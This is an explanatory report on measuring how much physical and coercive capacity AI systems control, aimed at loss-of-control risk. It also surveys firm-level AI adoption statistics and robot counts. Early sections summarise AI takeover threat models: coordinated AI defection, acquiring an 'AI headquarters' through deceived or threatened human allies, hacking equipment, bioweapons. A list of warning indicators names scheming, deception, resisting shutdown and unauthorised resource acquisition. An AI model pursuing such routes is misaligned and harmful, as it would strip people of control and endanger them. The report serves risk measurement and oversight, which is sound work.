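# Measuring how much physical and coercive capacity AI controls

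## Why physical and coercive capacity might decide a conflict with AI

AI systems write software, answer questions and, increasingly, operate machines. Some AI safety research studies loss of control, in which AI systems act against the people who run them and those people cannot stop them. The subject drew wide public attention in September 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad fears among experts, that people will use very powerful AI as a weapon and that people will lose control of it.

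If people did lose control of AI, the outcome would depend partly on what equipment the AI controlled. Physical capacity is the ability to make, move or power things with machines and infrastructure. Coercive capacity is the ability to compel people by force or the threat of it, through weapons, policing or detention. An AI system with neither can still lie, steal data and corrupt software, but to do more it needs people or machines to act for it. People disagree about how much capacity an AI system would need and how easily it could get it.

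### The argument from numbers

In a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if they coordinated. He leaves aside why they would want to. He thinks they could succeed even if they were no more capable than humans, because there could be so many of them.

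Karnofsky assumes, based on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that training a human-level AI would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system would still have the computers, and could use them to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and work out how to fit more copies onto it.

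AIs would have no bodies, and humans could in principle unplug their servers. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs could get around both problems by first acquiring an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies, whether paid, deceived or threatened, could rent the servers and buy the land in their own names, or the AIs could disguise what a company's existing servers were doing. From this base they could remotely operate robots and build military equipment, hack into computers until they could disable most of everyone else's equipment, or develop biological weapons. If people had already put AIs in charge of large numbers of drones and other military equipment, the AIs could defend a piece of territory from the start. Karnofsky expects deployment on that scale by default, although he does not think the danger depends on it.

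The number of copies is the least certain part of this argument. At 2021 prices, about a dollar per 10^17 operations, the assumed training run would cost $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Prices fall, but a project near that scale would probably have government backing. A government racing a rival might put its new workforce to work on drones, mines and surveillance before the scientific research and trading that Karnofsky imagines. It might also build its research sites with their own power supply and protection against missiles, in which case humans would have built the AI headquarters.

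An organisation that gained a million knowledge workers overnight would also struggle to manage them. It would have no jobs ready for most of them, and its lead over competitors might last only six months to two years. Turning research into physical products often takes longer than that, because somebody has to make prototypes, run trials and satisfy regulators. A new drug takes ten years or more. The conclusion could still hold, since a takeover might need far fewer copies, but these doubts make the number of AIs alone a poor guide to the danger. A smaller number of systems that already operate mines, drones and power supplies could matter more than a vast number that write reports.

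### Correlated defection

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate in what is called correlated defection, where many AI systems turn against their operators at about the same time because they share a model, a goal or a signal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may no longer be isolated when institutions depend on the same models and infrastructure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the danger as the point where society "could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

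*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) compares simultaneous failures of AI systems to a revolt or a coup. A single system that misbehaves would fail, because other systems would oppose it or alert the humans, so each system gains from defecting only if the others will defect too. There are therefore two stable states, one in which every system cooperates because the others would stop any that defected, and one in which none cooperates. A war, a run of visible failures, or messages between the systems could move the world from the first state to the second. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems have to defect before the rest follow.

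Physical and coercive capacity therefore affects both whether a defection would succeed and whether one would begin, since systems that calculate in this way would not attempt one that looked hopeless. Christiano's scenario takes place in a world where AI runs factories, warehouses and data centres, does most law enforcement and would fight any war. In February 2023, he thought people would probably be fine if every deep-learning system of the time turned on them at once. AI has advanced a lot since then, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, while noting growing evidence of the abilities that would contribute to one.

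In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Richard Ngo doubted that the coordination would happen. He argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day, which the world might not recover from but nobody thinks likely. Another commenter offered China's Warlord Era as a counterexample, since many military commanders seized power for themselves then without any strong agreement to do so. Ngo came to think that coordination looks difficult if each AI system has about the power of a company, and fairly easy if each has the power of a country. If he is right, the distribution of AI-controlled machinery among systems matters a good deal, as well as the total amount.

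### Two candidates for the threshold

The decisive threshold is the amount of physical and coercive capacity AI would have to control for correlated defection to succeed against human resistance. There are two competing ideas about what to measure it in.

One candidate is AI's share of all work. Karnofsky leans this way when he writes that the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans are what matter. Christiano similarly told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees, they have no other options and will eventually be unable to reverse the change. The other candidate is AI's share of physical and coercive capacity. The researcher Carl Shulman argued for this one in a comment on *What failure looks like*, saying that the story ends with AI controlling the means of coercive force, whatever the route, and that readers who miss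 this misunderstand the scenario. Christiano agreed about the end state but thought a literal robot army was beside the point, since there are easier ways to fail than by losing a clean war, and failure would probably come before any army could beat a united humanity.

The share of work AI does and the physical and coercive capacity it controls often rise together, but they need not. Suppose AI does most of a country's office work, including its accounts, code, contracts and customer service, but runs no weapons or power stations. The country would score high on the first measure and very low on the second. If the systems defected, payments and orders would stop and people could no longer trust much of the software, but they would still control the generators, the police and the army, and could cut the electricity to the data centres. They might hesitate to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki observe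 that an organisation can keep full legal authority and physical access to a system and still find it very hard to switch off, because it has no other way to do the work.

In the reverse case, AI does almost no office work, but it flies the armed drones and sets the output of the power stations. These tasks are a tiny share of all work. Yet Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how small groups could use AI to seize power, notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. War could plausibly lead to this situation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that wars between smaller powers make decision-makers more willing to grant AI systems riskier military powers, because speed and scale look more valuable under threat. That hypothesis still needs testing. An AI force of this kind might also win early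 battles but lose a longer war if it relied on people for fuel, ammunition and repairs.

Nobody has found the threshold in either unit. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the research priorities for a gradual loss of human influence still include finding the tipping points beyond which that influence is critically compromised.

### What an AI would need, according to RAND

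A 2025 study by the research institute RAND asked what human extinction would require. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI a conclusive extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change.

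Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably approach complete lethality, but the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but a few hundred megatons of certain much stronger greenhouse gases would leave nowhere habitable. Vermeer concludes that each of the workable scenarios would be extremely hard to carry out and could not happen by accident, but that the team could not rule them out.

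The study found that an AI would need four things, and that the attempt would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- integration with the key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery under computer control, such as chemical plants or the means of launching nuclear weapons;
- the ability to survive without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade people to help, or to deceive them for long enough.

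Causing human extinction is harder than defeating humanity. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control of a population could take as long as it liked to kill everyone, and could make some people do the killing. This is a strong objection for anyone trying to measure the danger, because the critical point is when people permanently lose control, and an AI could reach that point without being able to hunt down the last survivors.

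RAND's list is still useful because parts of it can be turned into numbers. Developers can test how a model behaves in contrived situations, but objectives can't be counted because there is no register of what deployed systems are trying to do. Researchers can score persuasion and deception in experiments, but the scores measure a model's skill and don't show what it could operate. Integration with physical systems is the easiest to count. In a 2025 exercise about a robot insurgency, RAND's examples of cyber-physical systems included robots, drones and the controls of water and power supplies, all of which could be listed. Survival without maintainers can partly be counted, by estimating how much of the mining, repair, power generation and chip-making that AI depends on would continue if the human workers left.

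### What counts as AI-controlled

A count of AI-controlled capacity needs a rule for what to include. A machine or process is AI-controlled when an AI system selects and carries out its actions without a person approving each one. It is AI-assisted when the AI recommends an action and a person decides. It is automated by fixed rules when it acts without approval but follows instructions engineers wrote in advance, as a thermostat does.

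A single power station could have fixed-rule automation, AI assistance and AI control. A governor that opens a valve when the turbine slows follows fixed rules. If a model forecasts demand and an operator then sets the station's output, the output is AI-assisted. If the model sets the output itself, the output is AI-controlled, even if an operator is watching and ready to stop it. Whether the operator could stop it in time is a separate question.

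In such a conflict, an AI's access to physical systems matters more than its intelligence, because a model with no connection to a turbine does not control it, however well the model scores on tests. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a system's affordances, the opportunities its surroundings give it to affect the world, from its permissions, the authority to use them.

A count of AI-controlled machines leaves out those that an AI could seize. Forethought, for example, considers systems with strong hacking abilities taking over robots that a military has already deployed. The count also leaves out cases where human approval has become a formality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. The participants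 were labelling data, which is very different from running a control room, so the experiment is a reason to distrust the "assisted" label but doesn't show how often it is wrong.

### Four quantities

The simplest measure is the number of machines. For robots, this is the operational stock, the estimated number in use on a given date, rather than the number sold in a year. For power stations it would be generating capacity, and for armies the number of weapons of each kind.

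The number of machines means little without their autonomy level, which is how much of a task they complete without human direction and in how wide a range of conditions. A million robots that need human guidance in every unfamiliar situation would be of limited use to an AI that had turned against the people guiding them.

Another factor is common command, meaning that one AI model, supplier or update channel can direct many machines at once. Ten thousand drones could defect together far more easily if they all ran the same model than if they ran fifty unrelated models. RAND has warned that a software update may be enough to put hostile AI in control of millions of robots. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

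The last quantity is override capacity, which is people's practical ability to stop an AI-controlled system, or do its work without it, in the time available. A large fleet that people can reliably shut down may be less dangerous than a small one they cannot. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people need more than an off switch. They also have to notice the problem, find the components responsible, have the authority to isolate them, and have a fallback that does not fail for the same reason. That fallback is often human skill, which can fade quickly. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided three months after they began working with AI.

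## What current AI statistics count and what they leave out

The best-known statistics on AI measure how many firms or employees use it, or which tasks people use it for, rather than any of these four quantities. These statistics could rise sharply without AI gaining control of any machines, and they might barely change if AI took over a country's power stations.

### Surveys of firms

The main American source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The Bureau asks employers whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the latest share answering yes at 25.0%. The sample is about 1.2 million businesses, but only 10 to 15% of those contacted reply, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), a review for the Economic Innovation Group,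 a US think tank.

The Census Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025, it asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". When it widened this to any business function, the share answering yes rose from 10% to 17%. In October 2026, because of an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new name seems to have made little difference. The consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the figure as 24.6% just before the change, and 24.2% and then 25.0% after it.

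A firm that already reports using AI can give it more to do without changing its answer. A manufacturer whose sales team uses a chatbot would answer yes both before and after it handed its production line to AI. The headline figure also gives every firm equal weight, so a shop with three employees counts as much as a company that runs a port. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that those firms had 32% of employment. Nobody knows what the share would be if firms were weighted by megawatts or vehicles. The survey excludes farms and covers only businesses, not armies or police forces, so it misses farm machinery and almost all coercive capacity.

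Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, covers enterprises with ten or more employees and breaks AI use down by technology. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* puts the share using AI at 20% in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8%. The definition of AI is broad enough to include chatbots, facial recognition and autonomous robots, all of which Ireland's statistics office lists as examples in CSO's *Artificial Intelligence*. A breakdown by technology could show more firms adopting AI that moves machines, which the Census Bureau's headline question cannot. But it would still count firms, so a warehouse with one self-driving cart would add as much to the total as a warehouse with a thousand.

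Even the number of adopters is uncertain. Goldschlag found estimates of the share of US firms using AI in 2025 that ranged from 9% to 78%. The highest comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives about technologies ranging from language models to robotics and autonomous vehicles. These executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so a firm can count as an adopter even if it uses AI very little. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the gap between surveys mostly to measurement, since firms were asked different questions.

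### Surveys of employees and records of use

The polling company Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI in their jobs. In August 2026, 16% used it daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Daily use was 44% in technology but between 8 and 17% in seven of the ten industries. Frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, which are mostly changes to desk work (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026).

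Gallup's figures might fall if AI took over machines, because Gallup can only question people who have jobs. If a control room went from twenty operators with an AI assistant to an AI system with two supervisors, it would contain fewer AI users even though AI was doing far more. Goldschlag also points out that some workers don't know they are using AI, because it is hidden inside specialised software. This could easily happen with industrial control software.

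The Anthropic Economic Index is based on conversations with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, rather than on survey answers. It sorts the conversations by work task and by whether the AI performs the task or helps a person perform it. Goldschlag reports that in the first edition, in 2025, software development and writing made up about half of use. In 36% of occupations, people used AI for at least a quarter of the occupation's tasks. The distinction between performing and helping is close to the one between AI-controlled and AI-assisted, which makes the Index more informative than a yes-or-no survey. But it covers only one company's models, so it would miss a factory's robots if they ran on another supplier's model.

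Labour exposure indices estimate which jobs AI could affect, whether or not anyone in those jobs uses it. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft built one in 2025 from conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot. As Goldschlag describes their method, they classified the work activities that came up, assessed how much of each the AI could cover and how successful it was, and used the results to calculate an "AI applicability score" for each occupation. AI did best at creating, processing and communicating information, so jobs made up of those activities look the most exposed.

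Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could automate 25% of work tasks, with high exposure in administrative and legal work and low exposure in construction and maintenance. Scores like these describe whole occupations, so they would stay the same if a particular firm put AI in control of its machines, at least until researchers rescored the occupations. Even then, a method based on chatbot conversations might miss the change.

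### Two utilities

Suppose two electricity companies each have 2,000 megawatts of power stations. Staff at the first use a chatbot to write to customers. Nobody at the second uses a chatbot, but an AI system handles dispatch. It decides from minute to minute how much each power station generates, and no person approves its decisions.

Both companies would answer yes to the Census Bureau's current question, and each would add one firm to the count. The question the Bureau dropped in November 2025 would, in principle, have separated them. Morris County EDC's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), a local development agency's copy of a Census article, explains that the old question was about producing goods or services rather than simple tasks like drafting emails. The change improved the survey's measure of how widely AI has spread but made the survey less useful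 for measuring what AI controls.

| Series | Email utility | Dispatch utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau, current question | One firm using AI | One firm using AI |
| Census Bureau, question before November 2025 | Probably not counted | One firm using AI |
| Eurostat, headline figure | One enterprise using AI | One enterprise using AI |
| Gallup | Every employee who uses the chatbot | Probably nobody |
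| Anthropic Economic Index | The emails, if the chatbot is Claude | Nothing, if the system runs on another company's model |
| Labour exposure index | The usual score for each occupation | The same scores |
| AI-controlled generating capacity | 0 megawatts | Up to 2,000 megawatts |

Gallup's survey even gets the order backwards, since the email utility would look like the heavier user of AI.

### Warning signs in behaviour

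Economic statisticians never set out to warn anyone about a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* does have that purpose. It borrows a method from the intelligence community, in which analysts decide in advance what would signal a coming threat and then look for documented cases. The Institute, a think tank, proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the operators did not intend;
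- manipulating users or operators, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control;
- deceiving people;
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement;
- acquiring resources without authorisation;
- goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing the wrong objective in situations unlike those in training;
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment while the system is in use.

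The warning levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 0 nobody has observed any of the indicators, and at Level 1 they have appeared only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 control mechanisms have failed and few ways to contain the damage remain. The Institute reports that all seven indicators have appeared in real deployments as well as experiments. By its own definitions, this rules out Levels 0 and 1.

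All seven indicators measure how AI behaves, not what it operates. Unauthorised resource acquisition comes closest, but it excludes everything people hand over willingly. If every utility in a country gave dispatch to AI systems that behaved perfectly, those systems would add nothing to the warning level. A deceptive customer-service bot that many companies had installed could raise the level to 3 even if it controlled no physical equipment. Physical capacity affects the level only when it causes harm, at Levels 4 and 5, so the warning comes late.

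Behaviour is still worth watching. AI's control of machines becomes dangerous in the way this report considers only if AI turns against people, and its behaviour can change with a single software update, while power stations and drones take longer to build. But the Institute's scale doesn't distinguish Level 3 in a country where AI controls 1% of electricity generation from Level 3 in a country where it controls 60%, although these are very different situations.

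### Turning permissions into a census

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, November 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more useful here. It focuses on three things that people can decide from outside the AI system: its deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances and its permissions. It sets aside the system's abilities and tendencies because researchers do not yet understand well enough how these contribute to a loss of control.

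They recommend precautions for each. Deployers should establish whether the context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure or military use, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. They should list every action that each affordance makes possible, then grant only the permissions the task requires, which computer security specialists call the principle of least privilege.

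These are instructions for managing one deployment at a time, but a census could use the same answers. The deployment context would give the site, sector and job. The affordances would show what equipment the AI can reach, in physical units such as megawatts, vehicles or weapons. The permissions would show which actions it can take without approval, and their limits. A census would also need the names of the model and its supplier to measure common command. It would need the time people would require to take over in order to measure override capacity.

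Suppose the dispatch utility filled in this form. Its AI can reach all 2,000 megawatts. It may set each station's output anywhere between 40% and 100% of capacity, but a person must approve every start-up and shutdown. With all the stations running, the AI can therefore add or withdraw 60% of 2,000 megawatts, or 1,200 megawatts, without asking anyone. For a whole country, the calculation would be

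C = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

where c is the capacity that each AI system can reach and p is the share of it that the system can change without approval. The units have to match, so megawatts and vehicles would need separate totals.

This total is correct only if the AI stays within its permissions, and an AI that had turned against its operators would have no reason to. If only a written instruction stops the AI from shutting down a station, the figure that matters in a conflict is the full 2,000 megawatts. If a separate switch blocks shutdown commands until a person turns a key, the figure stays at 1,200. The form would therefore need to record how the utility enforces each limit, and the statisticians should publish two totals, one for what AI is permitted to do and one for what it could do if it ignored its instructions.

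Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for the condition that such a census would try to detect. In this state, advanced AI systems have enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something sets it off, or could get enough by themselves. This is similar to the decisive threshold, although they do not estimate how much is enough. What the systems could get by themselves is the hardest part to count, because it includes equipment that no AI has been connected to yet.

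A census would also leave out most weapons because of military secrecy, and some civilian equipment because the Census Bureau withholds figures that might reveal confidential information about a business. About 28% of the state-level results in its business survey are missing for this reason, according to Goldschlag. The share could be higher for AI-run power stations, since a state may have only a few companies that own them.

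### Does adoption come before physical control?

Government statisticians and pollsters designed the existing series to track how AI is spreading and how it affects jobs and productivity, not to measure physical or coercive capacity. The series are useful for their intended purpose. For example, only 2% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment, which is worth knowing when people are predicting mass layoffs. Several of the series also allow comparisons over time, although the Census Bureau widened its question, so its figures from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Surveys of robot use by firms come closer to measuring physical capacity, but they have their own problems with units of measurement.

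The existing statistics would be more useful if adoption came before physical control, which is plausible. A company that trusts a chatbot with its email may become more willing to let a model control its machines, and by then it will have suppliers, engineers and contracts in place.

The best available evidence is from the longer questionnaire that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026. Bonney and colleagues found that among firms that used AI, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development and 41% for information technology. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common uses. Manufacturing, retail and wholesale lagged behind other sectors, and 66% of firms used AI only to help with tasks rather than to replace or create any. Figures from one winter can't show whether physical uses will eventually follow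 office uses.

Older surveys count somewhat against the theory that firms start using AI in the office and later move on to machines. When the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey asked about AI in 2018 and 2019, between 3 and 6% of firms used it, and Goldschlag lists manufacturing among the sectors where it was more common. In 2026 manufacturing was among the laggards. So AI seems to have been relatively common in factories before chatbots existed, and offices then overtook them. The comparison is loose because the two surveys defined AI differently.

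A proper test would follow the same firms for several years, starting with firms whose machines AI did not yet control. Researchers would check whether those that used AI in the office later gave it control of machines more often than those that didn't. They would have to compare firms of similar size in the same sector, because large firms adopt more technology of every kind. Willison calculates that by early October 2026 the AI adoption rate was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine. The Census Bureau already surveys the same businesses every twelve weeks for a year, but it would need to follow them for longer and ask what equipment AI controls.

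Even if adoption does come first, it will stop working as a warning once nearly every firm has adopted AI, when AI's control of machines could still be growing quickly. It would be simpler to ask firms what they intend to do. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months, and adoption had reached that level by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). More recently firms have guessed too low, but their predictions are still accurate enough to be useful. Lichtenberg reports that actual use is 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months earlier. Asking utilities, ports and factories which controls they plan to give to AI in the next six months would provide a better warning than counting the firms that use chatbots.

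## How many robots there are

Robots are easier to count than uses of AI because each one is a machine that a company builds, ships and installs. The main figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than in 2024. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, and IFR expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

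China installed 354,000 of the robots added in 2025, or 59%. That was nine times as many as the United States, the second-largest market. China's share of the robots already in use is smaller but rising. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) counted 2,027,000 there in 2024, about 43% of the world total.

### What counts as an industrial robot

*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) explains that IFR mostly follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in defining robots. ISO defines an industrial robot as a manipulator, meaning a set of jointed or sliding segments, that moves in at least three axes and does industrial work. It must run automatically from a program, without a person steering it by joystick. Engineers must be able to change its motions without altering the hardware (reprogrammable) and adapt it to a different kind of job by altering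 the hardware (multipurpose).

None of these conditions involves AI. A welding arm that has repeated the same movements since 2015 qualifies, although it follows fixed rules and is not controlled by AI. But the conditions affect what an AI could do with a robot it had seized. Anyone with access to the controller could give the arm new movements, but fitting a different tool might require a person or another robot on site.

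The definition leaves out many machines that move things. IFR generally excludes equipment built for one machine and controlled by it, such as the devices that load machine tools or place components on circuit boards. It also excludes automated storage and retrieval systems, which can run a whole warehouse. IFR counts an arm mounted on a self-driving platform twice, with the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. The combined machine is more versatile than either part because it can both travel and handle objects, but the totals don't list it separately.

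IFR gets its numbers from the companies that sell robots. Its members must report how many they installed, by country, industry and application, and other suppliers can choose to. National associations fill some of the gaps, though for legal reasons China's association can report only on its own members. Müller considers the coverage almost complete, but suppliers may report shipments instead of installations, and a shipped robot may sit in a warehouse until the following year. If a reseller exports a robot without telling the manufacturer, it appears in the data under the wrong country.

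The published tables are less detailed than the data behind them. IFR merges any figure based on fewer than four suppliers into a broader category to protect the suppliers' secrets. This could hide a small but important group of robots, such as those in one country's power stations. IFR has a category for customers in electricity, gas and water supply but none for armies or police forces. Müller says the statistics are meant to inform the robotics industry about itself, and they do that well.

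### How long a robot lasts

Suppliers know when they sell a robot but not when a factory scraps it. IFR therefore assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years, and it calculates the stock by adding up the last 12 years of installations. For Japan, the national association supplies its own figure. Müller gives this rule for the 2025 edition, and the 2026 figures are consistent with it.

IFR's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over 10 years* put the stock at 4.664 million in 2024. Growth of 9% would bring it to about 5.08 million in 2025, so the number of robots that left the count is

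4.664 + 0.60 − 5.08 ≈ 0.18 million

Using the rounded stock of 5 million gives 0.26 million robots removed, so a fair estimate is about 0.2 million. Under the 12-year rule, these are mostly robots that factories installed in 2013, and the formula removed them whether or not they still worked.

The true service life could be longer. A pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested that it might be closer to 15 years. A 15-year rule would also count robots installed from 2011 to 2013. If factories installed a little under 0.2 million in each of those years, the stock would be about 5.6 million, roughly a tenth higher.

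Robots' service life could also be shorter than IFR's formula assumes, since Müller expects low-cost robots to last less than five years. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) gives installations of about 542,000 in 2024. If the three previous years were similar and every robot lasted only five years, the stock would be about 2.8 million. This is an extreme case, because many factories buy more durable machines. But as cheap robots take a larger share of sales, IFR's formula will count more and more broken ones, and some of the reported growth in the stock will not be real.

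Müller does not think a full count of working robots is feasible for the foreseeable future, but a sample would be enough to correct the formula. A statistics office could ask a few thousand factories how many robots of each age they own and how many of those still run, then replace the 12-year assumption with a measured survival rate.

Asking firms only whether they use robots would have the same weakness as yes-or-no surveys of AI use. VerWey (2026) notes in *Physical AI*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that Amazon reports having a million robots in operation. Such a survey would count Amazon as one user. It would also need to define "robot" for the firms, because a manager might reasonably call an automated storage system a robot when IFR does not.

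A register of individual robots would be better still. Each robot would have a serial number, and its owner would have to report selling it, scrapping it or moving it to another site, much as car owners do in many countries. The register would replace the assumed service life with real dates and correct the errors that resellers cause. But its accuracy would depend on the owners' reports, and owners have little reason to report that a cheap robot has broken.

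### Service robots and drones

IFR counts robots outside industrial automation separately, as service robots. According to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Transport and logistics was the largest category, with 117,500 robots, followed by hospitality and then cleaning. Suppliers also sold 8,400 surgical robots and nearly 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for household tasks.

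These figures are one year's sales, not the number of robots in operation, and they are less reliable than the industrial figures. They come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. The previous edition's sample had 294 companies, according to IFR (2025), which strongly advises against comparing editions. A large supplier that joined or left the sample could account for much of the change between editions, so that change is not a reliable measure of growth.

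Adding up all robots would be a mistake because about 98% of the roughly 35 million robots that suppliers sold or installed in 2025 were consumer robots. If sales of robot vacuum cleaners fell by 5%, the world total would fall even if the number of industrial robots installed doubled.

IFR's definition of a robot also excludes drones and autonomous cars, as VerWey points out. An AI could direct both, so a measure of physical capacity needs another source for their numbers. Aviation registers are the obvious source for civilian drones, but they give a usable total only if they list aircraft rather than owners. Even then, they would miss unregistered drones and include crashed ones unless the owners reported the crash. Weight also matters, because a small camera drone adds much less to a country's physical capacity than an aircraft that carries 50 kilograms.

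### Why counts of humanoids disagree

Humanoid robots get the most attention and are the hardest robots to count. Reuters reported IFR's first figure for them, about 7,000 sold in 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped that year, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Another research firm, IDC, expected about 18,000, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. Wang (2026), an analyst at Interact Analysis, reported in *Humanoid robot production surges* that the firm had counted more than 20,000 produced. Counterpoint Research (2026) forecasts more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, up 210%, which implies about 16,000 in 2025.

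| Compiler | Humanoids in 2025 | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFR | About 7,000 | Sales for industrial and professional use, above 140 cm tall |
| Omdia | About 13,000 | Shipments |
| Counterpoint Research | About 16,000 (implied) | Shipments |
| IDC | About 18,000 | Shipments for six uses, including entertainment and research |
| Interact Analysis | More than 20,000 | Production |

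IFR's figure is the lowest partly because its definition is narrow. IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey*, the form it sends to suppliers, defines a humanoid as having a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception and either legs or wheels. It asks separately about robots above and below 140 cm, and the 7,000 includes only the taller ones. Many of the best-selling models are small, including Unitree's G1 series and AgiBot's X series, so this height limit could exclude a large part of the market. IFR also leaves out consumer and military humanoids, and some suppliers may not have replied.

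A company's own definition can be narrower still. UBTECH, a Chinese manufacturer, counts only robots taller than 160 cm that are neither toys nor remote-controlled. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* reports that UBTECH sold 1,079 of these in 2025 and that no other company delivered more than 1,000. Yet Omdia reports that UBTECH's competitor AgiBot shipped 5,168 humanoids that year. If both are right, more than 4,000 of AgiBot's robots did not meet UBTECH's definition.

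Smaller makers account for roughly three-quarters of the gap between Omdia and Interact Analysis. Omdia's figures for the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, total about 9,400 robots, which leaves about 3,600 for everyone else. Interact Analysis puts the same two companies above 11,000, which leaves about 9,000. Interact Analysis may have found more of the smaller makers, or it may have included robots that they had built but not yet shipped. Either is plausible, since China alone has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). China Daily (2026) reports that even well-known companies such as Tesla, Figure AI and Fourier shipped only 150 to 500 each.

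Far fewer robots do useful work than any of these totals suggest. Wang puts the number at around 10% of production, or about 2,000 robots, most of them in small trials. The rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. IFR describes its 7,000 as intended for commercial and professional work beyond research and entertainment. But Susanne Bieller, its secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions, or to companies that used them to generate AI training data. Carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per plant. The most likely reason the two counts differ is that IFR counts robots by the use suppliers sold them for, while Interact Analysis counts them by what buyers did with them.

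Estimates of total shipments for the first half of 2026 were closer together than earlier estimates, but they differed more on what the robots were used for. TechNode reports that Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted about 19,100 shipments, more than 70% of them for industrial and commercial applications. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, over 60% of them for entertainment, performance, data production and research.

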